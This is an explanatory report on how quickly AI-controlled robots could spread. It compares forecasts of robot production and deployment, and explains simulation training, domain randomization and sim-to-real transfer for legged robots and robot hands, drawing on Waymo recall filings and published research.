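# How fast robots can spread: simulation training, factory output and real-world testing

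## Why software copies in minutes and robots do not

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), a textbook that grew out of a Stanford course, describes how a robot works as a loop of seeing, thinking and acting. Cameras, laser scanners and other sensors take readings. Software uses them to estimate where the robot is and what surrounds it, and to choose a movement. Motors then carry out the movement, which changes the next readings. In classical factory automation, engineers arrange the whole workspace around the machine so that nothing unexpected happens. Newer robots have to cope with the unexpected, and more and more of them use a trained AI model to do it.

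A trained model is a file that can be copied in minutes, but somebody has to build each robot it controls from metal, magnets and wire, and then show that the robot works safely where people want to use it. People disagree about how much this slows the spread of AI that acts in the physical world.

The chip company NVIDIA publishes robot models that anyone can download. The files for one model, *GR00T-N1.6-3B*, total 6.57 gigabytes. They take just under nine minutes to download at 100 megabits per second, and under one minute at a gigabit per second. Each additional copy costs close to nothing. A newer model in the series, which NVIDIA (2026) released in April, has a licence that allows commercial use, so a company with a suitable robot can start using its copy immediately.

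Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, point out that even if robots' abilities jumped overnight, production would take time to catch up, because every robot needs components, a factory and workers. The comparison with software is a little unfair, because copying a model to a million computers is quick only when those computers already exist, and people built them over many years, mostly for other purposes. There is no comparable stock of idle general-purpose robot bodies.

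### The parts and kinds of robots

Most of a robot's moving parts are in its joints. The G1, a humanoid from the Chinese maker Unitree, has 29 joints in one configuration, with six in each leg, three at the waist and seven in each arm, not counting the fingers, according to *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory. A joint typically needs an electric motor, a sensor that reads its angle and a reducer, a precision gearbox that trades the motor's speed for force. With a ratio of 100, a motor turning 3,000 times a minute turns the joint 30 times a minute, with nearly 100 times the turning force after friction losses. But the gearing also multiplies the motor's inertia, as felt at the joint, by the square of the ratio (10,000 in this case), so a heavily geared limb gives way less readily when it bumps into something. Denain and Rivière say a humanoid usually has 20 to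 40 reducers, depending on the design.

Cameras cover the scene, but a robot's hand blocks their view of the object it is gripping, so the robot also needs touch or force sensors. A battery powers everything on a mobile robot, and hands add a considerable load. A pair of one commercial five-fingered model draws 200 watts on average. The computer may be on board or in a data centre, connected over a network. Hands range from cheap, sturdy grippers with two parallel fingers to multi-fingered designs that can turn an object within the grasp. The motors in those multi-fingered hands are small and often work close to their limits.

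Denain and Rivière sort robots into humanoids, four-legged robots, arms, wheeled robots and drones, which differ mostly in what their bodies make easy. An arm bolted to the floor has firm support but can't work beyond its reach, while an arm on a wheeled base can serve several workstations. Legs can handle steps and rough ground, but the robot must keep its balance while it works. Drones can reach places that have no ground route, but their energy is tightly limited. Gammelli and colleagues also count driverless cars as robots, though cars are unusual because their job is to get somewhere without touching anything, while most other useful robots have to touch things constantly.

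### What a policy is, and where its experience comes from

A robot's policy is the trained program that turns what the robot senses into what it does next. *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025), a survey of how robots handle objects, defines a policy as a function that takes observations, the robot's own state and, optionally, a description of the task, and outputs actions. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), an experiment with two-armed robots, the policy receives three camera images, 16 readings from the joints and grippers, and a written instruction. It outputs the next 30 actions, which cover about one second of movement. Each action consists of 16 numbers, with seven joint commands for each arm and one command for each gripper. This type of policy is called a vision-language-action model because its makers took a model already trained on images and text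 and trained it further to output movements.

Those numbers come from training, which adjusts the policy until its outputs work. Training requires experience, which can come from a simulator, people or the robot's own attempts.

In a simulator, the policy controls a virtual robot and improves by trial and error, with a score for doing well. *A roadmap for AI in robotics* (2025) explains that researchers usually do this before using a real robot because a simulator can supply enough rounds of practice, while feedback from a physical robot may be late or incomplete. Simulated practice can also be scaled up like software, by adding computers. But what works in the simulator may not work outside it, which the roadmap still describes as a challenge.

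In human demonstration, a person performs the task, often by steering the robot remotely (teleoperation), and the policy learns to imitate them. This avoids the flaws of simulated physics, but it takes skilled people's time. *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025), another survey, also notes that a policy trained only to imitate cannot do better than its demonstrations. NVIDIA nevertheless calls human data "the most scalable source of robot intelligence", though in a product announcement for a model built on that premise.

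Practice on a real robot has the right physics by definition, but it is slow. The same survey lists the reasons: learning takes a great many trials, a person has to reset the scene between them, and a bad movement can damage the robot or whatever is near it. A simulator can simply reload a saved state after a mistake, which is impossible after a real accident such as a chemical spill.

Developers combine these sources. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, the policy first learned from human demonstrations and then from operators who took over when a robot was going wrong. After that, up to 96 robots practised at once and pooled their attempts. The method imitated only the successful attempts, with extra weight on stretches that resembled the moments just before a failure. On a multi-step phone-packing task, the success rate rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. The 96-robot run took just under seven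 hours of operation, or about 660 robot-hours. People still had to mark every attempt as a success or a failure and reset every scene.

This kind of practice grows with the number of robots. *Learning While Deploying* (2026) describes a loop in which robots gather experience as they work, that experience improves their shared policy, and the improved policy goes back to the robots. Building more robots therefore also speeds up learning.

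### Updating robots that already exist

A robot's learned skills can be copied to other robots like software. Boston Dynamics, which makes the humanoid Atlas, advertises that once a single Atlas learns a task, the whole fleet can have it immediately. This is the company's claim about its own product, but the phone-packing experiment gives it some support. The researchers ran the 120 final test trials on two robots that had contributed no training data.

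The best public records come from Waymo, the driverless taxi company. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator, covers 3,871 driverless cars with driving systems produced from March 2022 onward. Waymo updated the software on all of them between 16 and 29 June 2026, without a visit to a dealer, because several cars had driven into freeway construction zones. The earliest incident in the filing was on 11 April, 66 days before the rollout began, while the rollout itself took 13 days.

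An update can reach thousands of machines in days and still leave the problem partly unsolved. *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reported two more Waymo recalls in November, over closed freeway lanes and over places where people direct traffic by hand. California's Department of Motor Vehicles had imposed the freeway ban, according to *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* (Chen, 2026).

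Copying software also copies its mistakes. In August 2025, Waymo released software that changed how its cars predict what other road users will do. The change sometimes caused a car that had stopped for a school bus to set off again before the bus had pulled in its stop arm. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) lists 3,067 affected cars, every driverless car with that software. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions. A bad policy can reach the whole fleet within a week, unlike a bad weld, which affects only one robot or one batch. That is a good reason to release software gradually, as Waymo did with the repair, which it validated first and then released in steps over 12 days.

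Waymo's case is also favourable because a single company owns all the cars and knows exactly what is on each one. *Physical AI* explains why other fleets may be harder. Two robots of the same model can differ in the placement of a camera, the wear on a fingertip or the settings of a motor controller, and any of these can turn a correct command into a wrong movement. Each machine therefore needs its own calibration, which cannot be copied from another robot. The monograph recommends trying a new policy on a small supervised group, alongside robots that still run the old one, and widening the release only if the results hold up. Copying a policy to a different kind of robot can fail outright. For example, a policy that relies on images from touch-sensitive fingertips cannot run on a hand that has none.

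### Three stages that overlap

Before robots can do a job in large numbers, people must train a policy to do the task, build the machines, and validate them. Validation means gathering enough evidence that a robot is reliable and safe for a stated use.

Suppose a company wants to deploy 100,000 warehouse robots (all numbers here are invented). Training the control policy takes 12 months. Real-world testing takes another 9 and requires the finished policy and a few hundred robots, which a workshop can build early on. Production takes 30 months, with 18 for building the factory and 12 for making the robots. Done one after another, these stages take 51 months. But factory construction can start before the policy works reliably, so the total time depends mostly on when the company is willing to risk ordering the factory.

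| When the company orders the factory | Months until all 100,000 robots are at work | If learning took no time | If building took no time | If proving took no time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 30 | 30 | 21 | 30 |
| Once the policy has learned the task | 42 | 30 | 21 | 42 |
| Once testing is complete | 51 | 39 | 21 | 42 |

In the top row, the company trains and tests the policy while it builds the factory and produces the robots. Training and testing take 21 months, while the factory and production take 30, so the factory and production determine the finish date. Even a perfect simulator that taught the policy overnight would not make the last robot arrive sooner. If the factory and production took no time, the company would still wait 21 months for a trained and tested policy. In the lower rows, faster learning does help, because the company waits to invest until it has seen the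 policy work. The value of faster learning therefore depends partly on how much risk investors will take.

The top row also shows that updates let a factory build robots before their policy is finished. The factory opens in month 18, three months before testing ends, and makes 25,000 robots in that time if it produces them at an even pace. They can stay in storage with the unfinished policy until testing ends, when one update lets them all start work.

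By building early, however, the company is betting that any remaining changes will be to software. If the tests show that the gripper is too weak, it will have 25,000 robots that need new hands, which a software update can't provide.

### Doubling time

The easiest way to compare growth in production is by doubling time, the time yearly output takes to double. (People also use the term for the number of robots in existence, so it helps to check which one they mean.) If output starts at N robots a year and doubles every d years, then after t years it is N × 2^(t/d).

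Suppose, again with invented numbers, that factories make 1,000 robots this year and that output doubles every 12 months. Ten doublings multiply output by 2^10, or 1,024, so in ten years it passes a million a year. If output doubles every six months, it reaches that level in five years. While output doubles annually, about half of all the robots ever made are less than a year old, and the total number in existence also doubles about once a year. Most of the growth comes late. After five doublings, output is 32,000 a year, about 3% of its level after ten.

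## Three views of how fast robots will spread

Forecasters disagree about how quickly robot output can double and about what has to happen before the doubling starts. Some expect the world to make a billion robots a year within about five years of robots becoming able to do most manual work. Others expect output to grow fast by industrial standards but well below that pace, because factories and parts suppliers will limit it. A third group thinks there are bigger obstacles than production, because robots can't yet do most manual jobs and people will take years to trust them with the jobs they learn.

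### A billion robots a year within five years

Benjamin Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* (2025) works through the optimistic case with rough numbers. It starts from robots that can truly replace human workers, which did not exist at the time. Todd thought the robots of 2025 barely had a toddler's dexterity.

Todd first projects how the cost of a humanoid robot will fall as production grows. A humanoid cost about $100,000, and makers built perhaps 10,000 a year. Solar energy has become about 20% cheaper with every doubling of production, and Todd applies the same rate to robots. After n doublings, a robot would cost $100,000 × 0.8^n. Ten doublings would multiply output by about 1,000 and cut the cost to roughly $10,700, close to the cost of making a car.

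The 20% is a middle value. Estimates for other industries run from 5% to 40%, and the answer depends heavily on which one applies: after the same ten doublings, a robot would cost about $60,000 at 5% and about $600 at 40%. (Such curves normally count every unit ever made, not yearly output, but the two grow at nearly the same rate while output rises exponentially.)

Todd thinks the cost could fall further, because a humanoid contains about a tenth of the material in a car. That suggests a cost of $1,000, which Todd doubles to $2,000 in case the parts for fine movement stay hard to make. The cost curve gives a similar figure of about $2,500 at a billion robots a year, which is between 16 and 17 doublings above 10,000, with the cost falling 20% per doubling.

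A $10,000 robot that works around the clock for three years costs about 40 cents an hour. Maintenance roughly doubles that, and electricity adds 3 cents. Running the AI might cost as much as $10 an hour at first, but Todd expects that cost to become negligible within six years because the software gets about three times more efficient each year. The total would then be less than $1 an hour, and perhaps less than 20 cents for a $2,000 robot. A worker in a rich country costs 10 to 100 times more, so Todd expects buyers to want about a billion robots a year.

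Todd thinks car factories could supply the robots, much as carmakers switched to making planes and tanks in the Second World War. The world makes about 90 million cars a year at 1,500 kilograms each, or 135 billion kilograms. If those factories produced half that weight in 80-kilogram robots, they would make about 840 million a year. Todd rounds this to a billion and thinks the switch might take less than five years.

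Without the car factories, it would take much longer to reach a billion robots a year. Starting from 10,000 a year, it would take about 17 years if output doubled annually, a pace Tesla has beaten in many years. At 30% annual growth, which many large companies have sustained and which Todd treats as the minimum, it would take 44 years. But Todd guesses that superintelligent AI could make the expansion 2 to 10 times faster than history suggests, which would cut the 17 years to between two and nine.

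Todd shared the estimate on the forum LessWrong, where some comments on *Once robots can do physical jobs* argued for faster growth and others for slower. Reaching a billion robots in five years takes tenfold growth every year, but one commenter who took a quick look at the wartime data thought combat aircraft production had risen tenfold over the first year or two and then roughly doubled each year. The commenter still guessed five years for robots. Todd broadly agreed, but conceded that wartime factories had not quite kept up tenfold growth for that long. If robot production started at 10,000 a year and followed the aircraft pattern, it would take 14 or 15 years to reach a billion.

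The same commenter expected production to reach a billion robots a year within about a year of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. In this scenario, the AI could study every existing maker's records, spend a week designing a robot and a plan for refitting factories, and six months later have those factories producing robots at a rate of a million a year. The commenter cited SpaceX, which seems to move about five times as fast as Blue Origin, as evidence that good management matters this much. Todd found another fivefold speed-up plausible. But that would cut the time to one year only if the ordinary case takes five, and if the ordinary case takes 15, the same speed-up would bring it down to three.

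Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, also expects AI to get past physical limits quickly. In an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he argued that the main obstacle after human-level AI arrives will be a lack of bodies and infrastructure, and that a rapid economic transformation will overcome it. Robots could speed this up by building more robots. In *The Industrial Explosion*, the research group Forethought thinks the number of robots could double about once a year with today's physical technology.

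### Fast growth, held back by factories and parts

Todd asked readers who knew about manufacturing to comment, and one replied that the final factory very rarely limits output. A large car plant relies on nearby suppliers of motors, pumps and seats, which have their own suppliers further out, and a shortage anywhere can stop the line. The reader also thought cars were the wrong comparison, because a car seat fits with plenty of tolerance, while a humanoid's joints need precision and then somebody has to calibrate the whole body. The reader instead compared humanoids to complex medical robots that cost around $3 million, and expected the path from laboratory to volume production to take 20 years.

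The comparison with medical robots looks too pessimistic. Basic four-legged robots already sell for about $1,600, as Denain and Rivière note, though those have no hands.

Several LessWrong commenters pointed out that weight is a poor measure of the work that goes into a robot, because an 80-kilogram humanoid has more motors and joints than a 1,500-kilogram car. One suggested counting a kilogram of robot as twice the work of a kilogram of car. Todd accepted this. It would cut his estimate from 840 million robots to about 420 million, but the estimate is so rough that the change hardly matters.

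Raw materials may matter more. Humanoids need rare-earth metals such as neodymium, whose supply is already tight. Todd also mentions a suggestion that making a billion robots a year would take ten times the world's current lithium output, but that seems too high. A two-kilowatt-hour battery would run a robot for nearly seven hours at the 0.3 kilowatts Todd assumes. A billion of these batteries would hold 2 billion kilowatt-hours, about as much capacity as the world's battery factories now produce in a year, by Denain and Rivière's count. Doubling battery production would be a big task, but much smaller than increasing lithium mining tenfold.

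Denain and Rivière base a forecast on worries of this kind. They suppose that robots suddenly become useful enough for demand to jump at the end of 2027, when makers are producing about 200,000 humanoids a year. They find it plausible that output would reach 5 to 10 million a year three years later. Tenfold annual growth would bring it to 200 million, but they forecast less because new factories take time to build and reducers are scarce.

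They also assume that ordinary engineers, managers and factory workers run the expansion, and they mostly set aside robots that build robots. Their forecast therefore leaves out the two things the fastest forecasts depend on. They expect robot labour to shorten their timelines once the first few waves of capable robots are at work.

### Robots that can do the work, and that people trust

Rodney Brooks thinks the humanoids companies are building now won't learn to do most manual work. He has built robots for decades, including the Roomba vacuum cleaner. He also has a commercial interest in the question, because his current company makes wheeled warehouse robots.

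The selling point of a humanoid is that it can take over a person's job without rearranging the workplace, which requires hands about as good as a person's. The humanoid makers Figure and Tesla planned to teach their robots mainly with video of people doing tasks. Brooks, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), argues that video leaves out the data that matter most.

People who favour learning from video can point to speech recognition, image labelling and language models, which all improved enormously once engineers stopped writing rules by hand and let a network learn from huge amounts of data. Brooks replies that in each case engineers first put the data into a form that suited the problem. Speech software, for example, cuts sound into short frames and splits it into frequency bands, using methods that grew out of telephone engineering and preserve what a listener needs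 to understand speech. People already knew how to record and send sound, pictures and text, but nobody has an equivalent technology for touch.

Human hands rely heavily on touch. The hairless skin of a hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Brooks describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University. In the first, a woman takes seven seconds to pick a match out of a box and light it. In the second, her fingertips are numbed, and she fumbles several attempts and takes about four times as long.

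One of Brooks's readers objected that this shows only what happens to someone who learned with touch and then lost it, and that a machine that never had touch might learn to use other cues. Brooks answered that other kinds of sensors might well help, but that ordinary cameras alone would not be enough.

Brooks also thinks companies are teaching robots the wrong thing. Their policies react to the sensor readings at each moment, while people seem to follow a plan and adjust it by touch. He concludes that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. He expects that in fifteen years there will be plenty of robots that people call humanoids, but they will have wheels for feet and, often, simple grippers for hands.

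As part of this argument, Brooks cited 15 household tasks as examples of what robots couldn't do. They came from *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, a challenge that his colleague Benjie Holson wrote partly to show that robotics needed new techniques. The tasks included using a key, turning a sock inside out and making a peanut butter sandwich. Holson thought the hardest might take a year or a year and a half. Within months, the company Physical Intelligence had completed 11 of the 15, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*.

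The robots in Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) had no force sensors. The policy can infer force from a wrist camera close to the fingers, which shows how the rubber fingertips and the object bend. The company needed less than nine hours of data for most tasks. Without earlier training on many other robot tasks, a model did not succeed at any of the tasks tested.

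These results count against Brooks's claim that cameras can't teach such tasks. They are much weaker evidence against his date for profitable use, because the average success rate was only 52%. The company had not tried to maximize that rate, and practice on real robots can raise such rates a lot, as in the phone-packing experiment, but it takes many hours of robot time. The hardware also limited performance, because the gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve and could peel an orange only with a tool.

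The tasks could also be captured on camera. Brooks gives an example that depends on touch instead, which is reaching into the inner pocket of a bag and picking out the right object. Holson told Scientific American that nobody yet knows how robots will get around problems like that.

Holson cut his estimate for home robots from at least 15 years to at least six. He now sees reliability and safety as the biggest obstacle. A policy that works in a demonstration may fail when the table, lighting or sock changes, and each step towards handling more variety takes about ten times as much data.

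A software update can improve a robot's policy but not its hands, so it matters which of the two is holding robots back. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a discussion with Lee in the magazine *Asterisk*, Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation group METR leans towards thinking it is the policy. Cotra points out that companies already make thousands of humanoids a year, so AI would have many bodies to use straight away if it became good enough to operate them.

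Teleoperation provides some evidence for this. One LessWrong commenter linked to a video in which a person steers a robot through making coffee, emptying a dishwasher and folding laundry. Students had built the robot from about $30,000 of parts. If a person can do these chores through the robot, its body is good enough for those chores. But this is weak evidence about finer work. Holson estimated from videos that robots trained by teleoperation were accurate to within one to three centimetres, and people who steer them usually can't feel the forces at the robots' wrists.

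Even robots that can do a job may spread slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish three stages: improving AI methods, building useful products with them, and getting those products adopted. Each stage has its own speed limit, and safety sets that limit where mistakes are dangerous.

Driverless cars are their example in the physical world. Better software let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data, which improved the software again. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, went through a similar loop in hours. The cars took more than two decades because developers could expand real-world driving at each stage only as far as safety allowed.

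Pre-release tests can also mislead. Narayanan and Kapoor describe software from the company Epic that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which in practice meant the doctor had already spotted the problem.

Their other precedent is electricity, which did little for productivity until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station. Factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise work around production lines before they saw large gains. The comparison fits badly with a humanoid that can step into a person's job, since the owner would have little to redesign. But a robot like that needs the dexterity that Brooks thinks is far off, and less capable robots need workplaces that suit them.

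Narayanan and Kapoor believe these limits would hold however fast AI methods improved, and *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* extends the argument to AI that improves itself. The two decades of work on driverless cars are hard to interpret, because for much of that time developers were waiting for AI that could drive at all. Cotra thinks this was the bigger obstacle. If so, a new kind of robot that starts with much better AI could spread faster, although its makers would still have to show it is safe.

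Timothy B. Lee is a journalist who has written about driverless cars and delivery robots. He expects it to take years before most taxis are driverless, even though Waymo's technology already works, because building factories and getting regulatory approval take time.

Starship's delivery robots, which are wheeled boxes that carry lunches along pavements at four miles an hour, are an even simpler case. When Lee saw them at George Mason University six years before the discussion, he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal, but its robots still aren't everywhere, even though the hardware needed no major breakthrough. Lee suspects the causes include reliability, repairs, the human labour the robots need and thin profits.

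Thin profits may be limited to lunch delivery. Todd expects the first robots that can replace workers to earn margins of 90% or more, which would pay for a lot of repairs, but he may have underestimated how many they will need. One commenter calculated that a car running 20 hours a day for three years would travel about a million miles, 22 times the distance an average American drives, and estimated maintenance at about 220% of the purchase price. Even if maintenance cost that much every year, a $10,000 robot would cost only about $3 an hour. Frequent breakdowns are a more serious problem. Lee gives the example of a humanoid that has to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow has worn out.

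### When each forecast starts

Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a prototype with human abilities to 100 million or a billion affordable, repairable robots. This forecast isn't directly comparable with Todd's five years or the "decades" of Narayanan and Kapoor, because the three forecasts start at different points and measure different things.

| Who | Starting point | What they expect |
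|---|---|---|
| Todd | Robots can replace human workers | A billion made per year, perhaps in under 5 years |
| A commenter on Todd's estimate | Superintelligence arrives | A billion made per year in about 1 year |
| Denain and Rivière | Demand for robots jumps | 5 to 10 million humanoids made per year after 3 years |
| Lee | A prototype has human abilities | 100 million to a billion robots in use after 10 to 20 years |
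| Brooks | September 2025 | First profitable humanoids with minimal dexterity after more than 10 years |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | AI methods improve | Large economic effects over decades |

Todd and Brooks could both be right. If humanoids with minimal dexterity aren't profitable until after 2035, robots that can do most manual work will probably come even later, and Todd's five years would start only then. Neither forecast alone gives a date for widespread robots.

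Todd's and Lee's forecasts start from nearly the same moment, so they do disagree. The gap is wider than the difference in years, because Lee counts robots in use and Todd counts robots made each year. If each robot worked for three years, making a billion a year would keep three billion in use. But Todd's slower cases are close to Lee's forecast. Annual doubling takes 17 years, and Todd told a commenter that a standard industrial path could take 20 to 30 years at the long end. Much of their disagreement is about whether car factories can switch to making robots and how much AI can speed up the work.

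In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (2026), Brooks warns that forecasters often jump from one time scale to another. He writes that new research ideas take ten to twenty years to reach solid laboratory demonstrations. Physical Intelligence needed only months for Holson's tasks because it was extending a method that already worked. Touch may need a new research idea, in which case the longer time scale would apply.

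### The questions that divide them

Cotra and Lee each named evidence that would change their minds. A stagnant field of general-purpose robotics would make Cotra expect the robot path to take longer. Lee would expect faster progress if the number of cheap, reliable humanoids rose quickly, even if their hands were poor, because people could redesign machines with bigger knobs. Behind these signs are five questions:

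1. How much can simulation teach? If a simulator can teach a robot to handle objects, capable robots could arrive much sooner. Brooks's argument about touch gives a reason for doubt, since a simulator has to reproduce the forces that a hand would feel.

2. How much real-world data do robots need? Language models learned from the internet, and robots have nothing comparable, a shortage that the roboticist Ken Goldberg calls the data gap. Cotra expects AI to learn from fewer examples as it improves. Holson's experience is that each step towards more variety takes ten times more.

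3. How fast can output grow? Todd's five years require tenfold growth every year, while Denain and Rivière's plausible range works out at roughly threefold. The difference depends on how far existing factories can switch to robots and how quickly suppliers of precise parts can expand.

4. How much testing does reliability take? Lee recalls that when Waymo's software handled 99% of cases, nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%. A larger fleet gathers evidence faster, but developers can't safely deploy a large fleet until they have enough evidence.

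5. Would robots that build robots remove these limits? One LessWrong commenter thought that this would dominate growth. Todd expected it to matter little at first, because factories can still hire people, and to matter more once workers become hard to find. Robots could then staff factories and build new ones, but a faster supply of robots would not by itself show that they are safe to use.

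## How simulation training works, and why walking was learned first

Simulation training has advanced furthest with walking. Legged robots now routinely walk with policies trained entirely in a simulator, according to *Physical AI*, while robots that handle objects usually still need some real-world data. Sim-to-real transfer means taking a policy trained in a simulator and running it on a physical robot. The transfer is called zero-shot when the policy gets no further training on data from that robot.

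### The training loop

In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) taught a four-legged robot called ANYmal to climb stairs and cross rough ground. They started with a virtual copy of the robot, which has to include the size and weight of each part, how far each joint can move and how each motor responds. They built the terrain from square tiles of flat ground, slopes, bumps, stairs and obstacles. The simulator calculates the forces on every part, advances the scene by 0.005 seconds, and repeats. The policy chooses a new movement every fourth time step, or 50 times per simulated second.

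A graphics processor can do thousands of similar calculations at once, so the researchers ran 4,096 copies of the robot in parallel. Each copy collected a reward, a running score for good behaviour. The robots earned points for matching the commanded speed and direction, and lost points for jerky movements, straining their joints and knocking their legs against things. A robot that landed on its body had to start again.

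The researchers used proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm for this kind of work, to update the policy after every 24 movements, or about half a second. PPO trains a second network to predict how much reward a robot will collect from its current situation. It makes a movement slightly more likely in similar situations if it leads to more reward than predicted, and slightly less likely if it leads to less. A robot that crossed its tile of the course moved to a more difficult one, and a robot that fell well short moved back to an easier one. After 1,500 updates, the simulated robots could climb 20-centimetre steps nearly every time.

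The researchers then copied the policy to the real ANYmal. It climbed up and down stairs, but less reliably than in the simulator. The real robot built its map of the ground from laser scans, and the map was far from perfect. The map's flaws mattered most at high speed, so the researchers limited the robot to 0.6 metres a second.

Developers usually respond to a failure like this by going back to the simulator. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) describes a cycle in which developers test the policy on the robot, correct the simulator errors that the test exposes, and retrain the policy. They repeat this until the policy is reliable.

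### Randomizing the simulator

No simulator matches the world exactly. Real parts bend, gears have some slack, and everything wears. The differences that make a policy do worse on the real robot are called the reality gap. One way to deal with them is domain randomization, which means varying the simulator's physics and appearance during training so that the real world falls within the range the policy has met. *Physical AI* writes the aim as:

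max_θ E_{ξ∼p} [ J(π_θ; ξ) ]

Here θ is the set of adjustable numbers in the policy's network, and π_θ is the policy with those numbers. The symbol ξ is one complete set of simulator settings, such as the friction of the floor, the weight of each limb and the delay before a motor responds. The developers choose p, the distribution from which the computer draws these settings. J is the policy's expected total reward in a simulator with settings ξ, and E is the average over many random draws of ξ. Training adjusts θ to make this average as large as possible. In practice, each of the thousands of simulated robots gets its own draw.

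Suppose a floor is equally likely to be slippery, ordinary or sticky. In this example, with invented scores, one policy scores 100 on the ordinary floor and 20 on each of the others, for an average of 47. Another scores 70 on all three. Training only on the ordinary floor would favour the first policy, which would fail if the real floor were slippery. Training on all three would favour the second because its average is higher.

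The example also shows a drawback, because the winning policy is worse on an ordinary floor. *Physical AI* warns that very wide ranges produce cautious policies, and that even a range that includes the true value can be of little use if the computer almost never draws settings close to it. Settings should also change as often as they do in reality. For example, an object's weight stays fixed during an attempt, while sensor noise changes with every reading.

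A policy with a memory can do better than a compromise by adapting to current conditions. If the robot's feet slipped in the last second, the policy can adjust for a slippery floor.

### Using data from the real robot

Randomization works better when the ranges are centred on realistic values, so developers also measure the robot. In a process called system identification, they send the same commands to the real and simulated robots, compare the movements, and adjust the simulated robot until its movements match. The test movements have to be chosen well, because slow movements reveal little about how quickly a motor responds, and a weak motor with a light load can move much like a strong motor with a heavy one. Adjusting numbers also can't fix a simulator that leaves something out, such as a twisting cable.

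Measuring a few numbers was not enough to simulate ANYmal's motors. Well-known physics describes the robot's rigid limbs, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) explains, but a command passes through software, electronics and springs before it produces force at a joint. In *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (2019), Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues considered this process nearly impossible to model accurately by hand. They recorded commands and the resulting forces on the real robot, trained a network to predict the forces from the commands, and used that network in the simulator for each of the 12 joints. A policy trained in this hybrid simulator beat ANYmal's previous speed record by 25%.

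The ASAP method does something similar for a whole humanoid. Developers run a simulator-trained policy on the real robot and record what happens. They use the recordings to train a network that adjusts the actions inside the simulator until the simulated robot moves like the real one. Then they continue training the policy in the adjusted simulator. *Physical AI* reports that on a Unitree G1, ASAP copied fast whole-body movements more accurately than system identification or randomization did.

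Developers can also fine-tune a policy with practice on the robot itself, as in the phone-packing experiment. Some robots can learn without a simulator. In *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues taught a small four-legged robot to walk entirely through real-world practice. Four-legged robots can now learn to walk this way within minutes.

Humanoids are less stable. In *STRIDE*, Bohlinger and Peters (2026) designed a method efficient enough to use on a real humanoid and tested it on one simulated robot at a time. The robot learned to walk forward after about 13 minutes of experience, but it fell about 440 times, or roughly once every two seconds. If a person needed a minute to stand a real robot up after each fall, those 13 minutes of practice would take more than seven hours, and the falls might break the robot.

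Most walking policies therefore learn in a simulator, but even a zero-shot policy can depend on real data. Rudin and colleagues never trained their policy on the real ANYmal, but their simulator included a motor network like the one Hwangbo and colleagues had developed, and sensor noise based on measurements from the robot. Somebody has to collect that data again for a new robot with different motors.

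### From a robot hand to walking in minutes

Domain randomization first succeeded with images. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained a network to locate objects on a table using only simulated images. They covered everything in random colours, gradients and checks, moved the lights and the camera, and added up to ten irrelevant objects, with no attempt at realism. They were testing whether, with enough variety in training, the real world would be just another variation to the network. The network's average error was about 1.5 centimetres on 480 real webcam images, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 centimetres on simulated ones. It was still accurate enough for a robot to pick objects out of clutter.

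OpenAI then applied the idea to movement. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) trained a policy to turn a block to a requested position in a five-fingered robot hand without dropping it. They randomized the weight of the block and the hand's parts by up to 50% either way and friction by up to 30%, varied the strength and damping of the joints, and altered gravity slightly. They also added delays, slack in the motors and small random pushes to stand in for effects they could not model.

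They measured the policy by counting how many turns in a row the hand completed, up to 50. The median was 50 in the simulator and 13 on the real hand, where ten trials ranged from 1 to 50. A policy trained without any randomization had a median of zero on the real hand. Randomizing everything except the physical properties raised the median only to two, so varying those properties was essential.

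Randomization also lengthened training. The policy needed about three years of simulated practice without randomization, which took an hour and a half, but about 100 years to reach the same level with it, which took 50 hours on 6,144 processor cores and eight graphics processors. Nakashima (2018) reported that OpenAI paid Google $3,500 for the computing.

A policy with a memory also completed about twice as many turns in simulation as one without, according to OpenAI's *Learning dexterity*. On the real hand, the median was 13 turns with memory and 3.5 without. After the policy had handled a simulated block for five seconds, the researchers could predict from its memory, with 80% accuracy, whether the block was larger or smaller than average.

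The hand had touch sensors, but Andrychowicz and colleagues left them out of the policy's inputs because the readings depended on things like temperature and air pressure and would have been hard to simulate. This fits Brooks's argument about touch. The policy instead used fingertip positions from a motion-capture system, which a household robot would lack.

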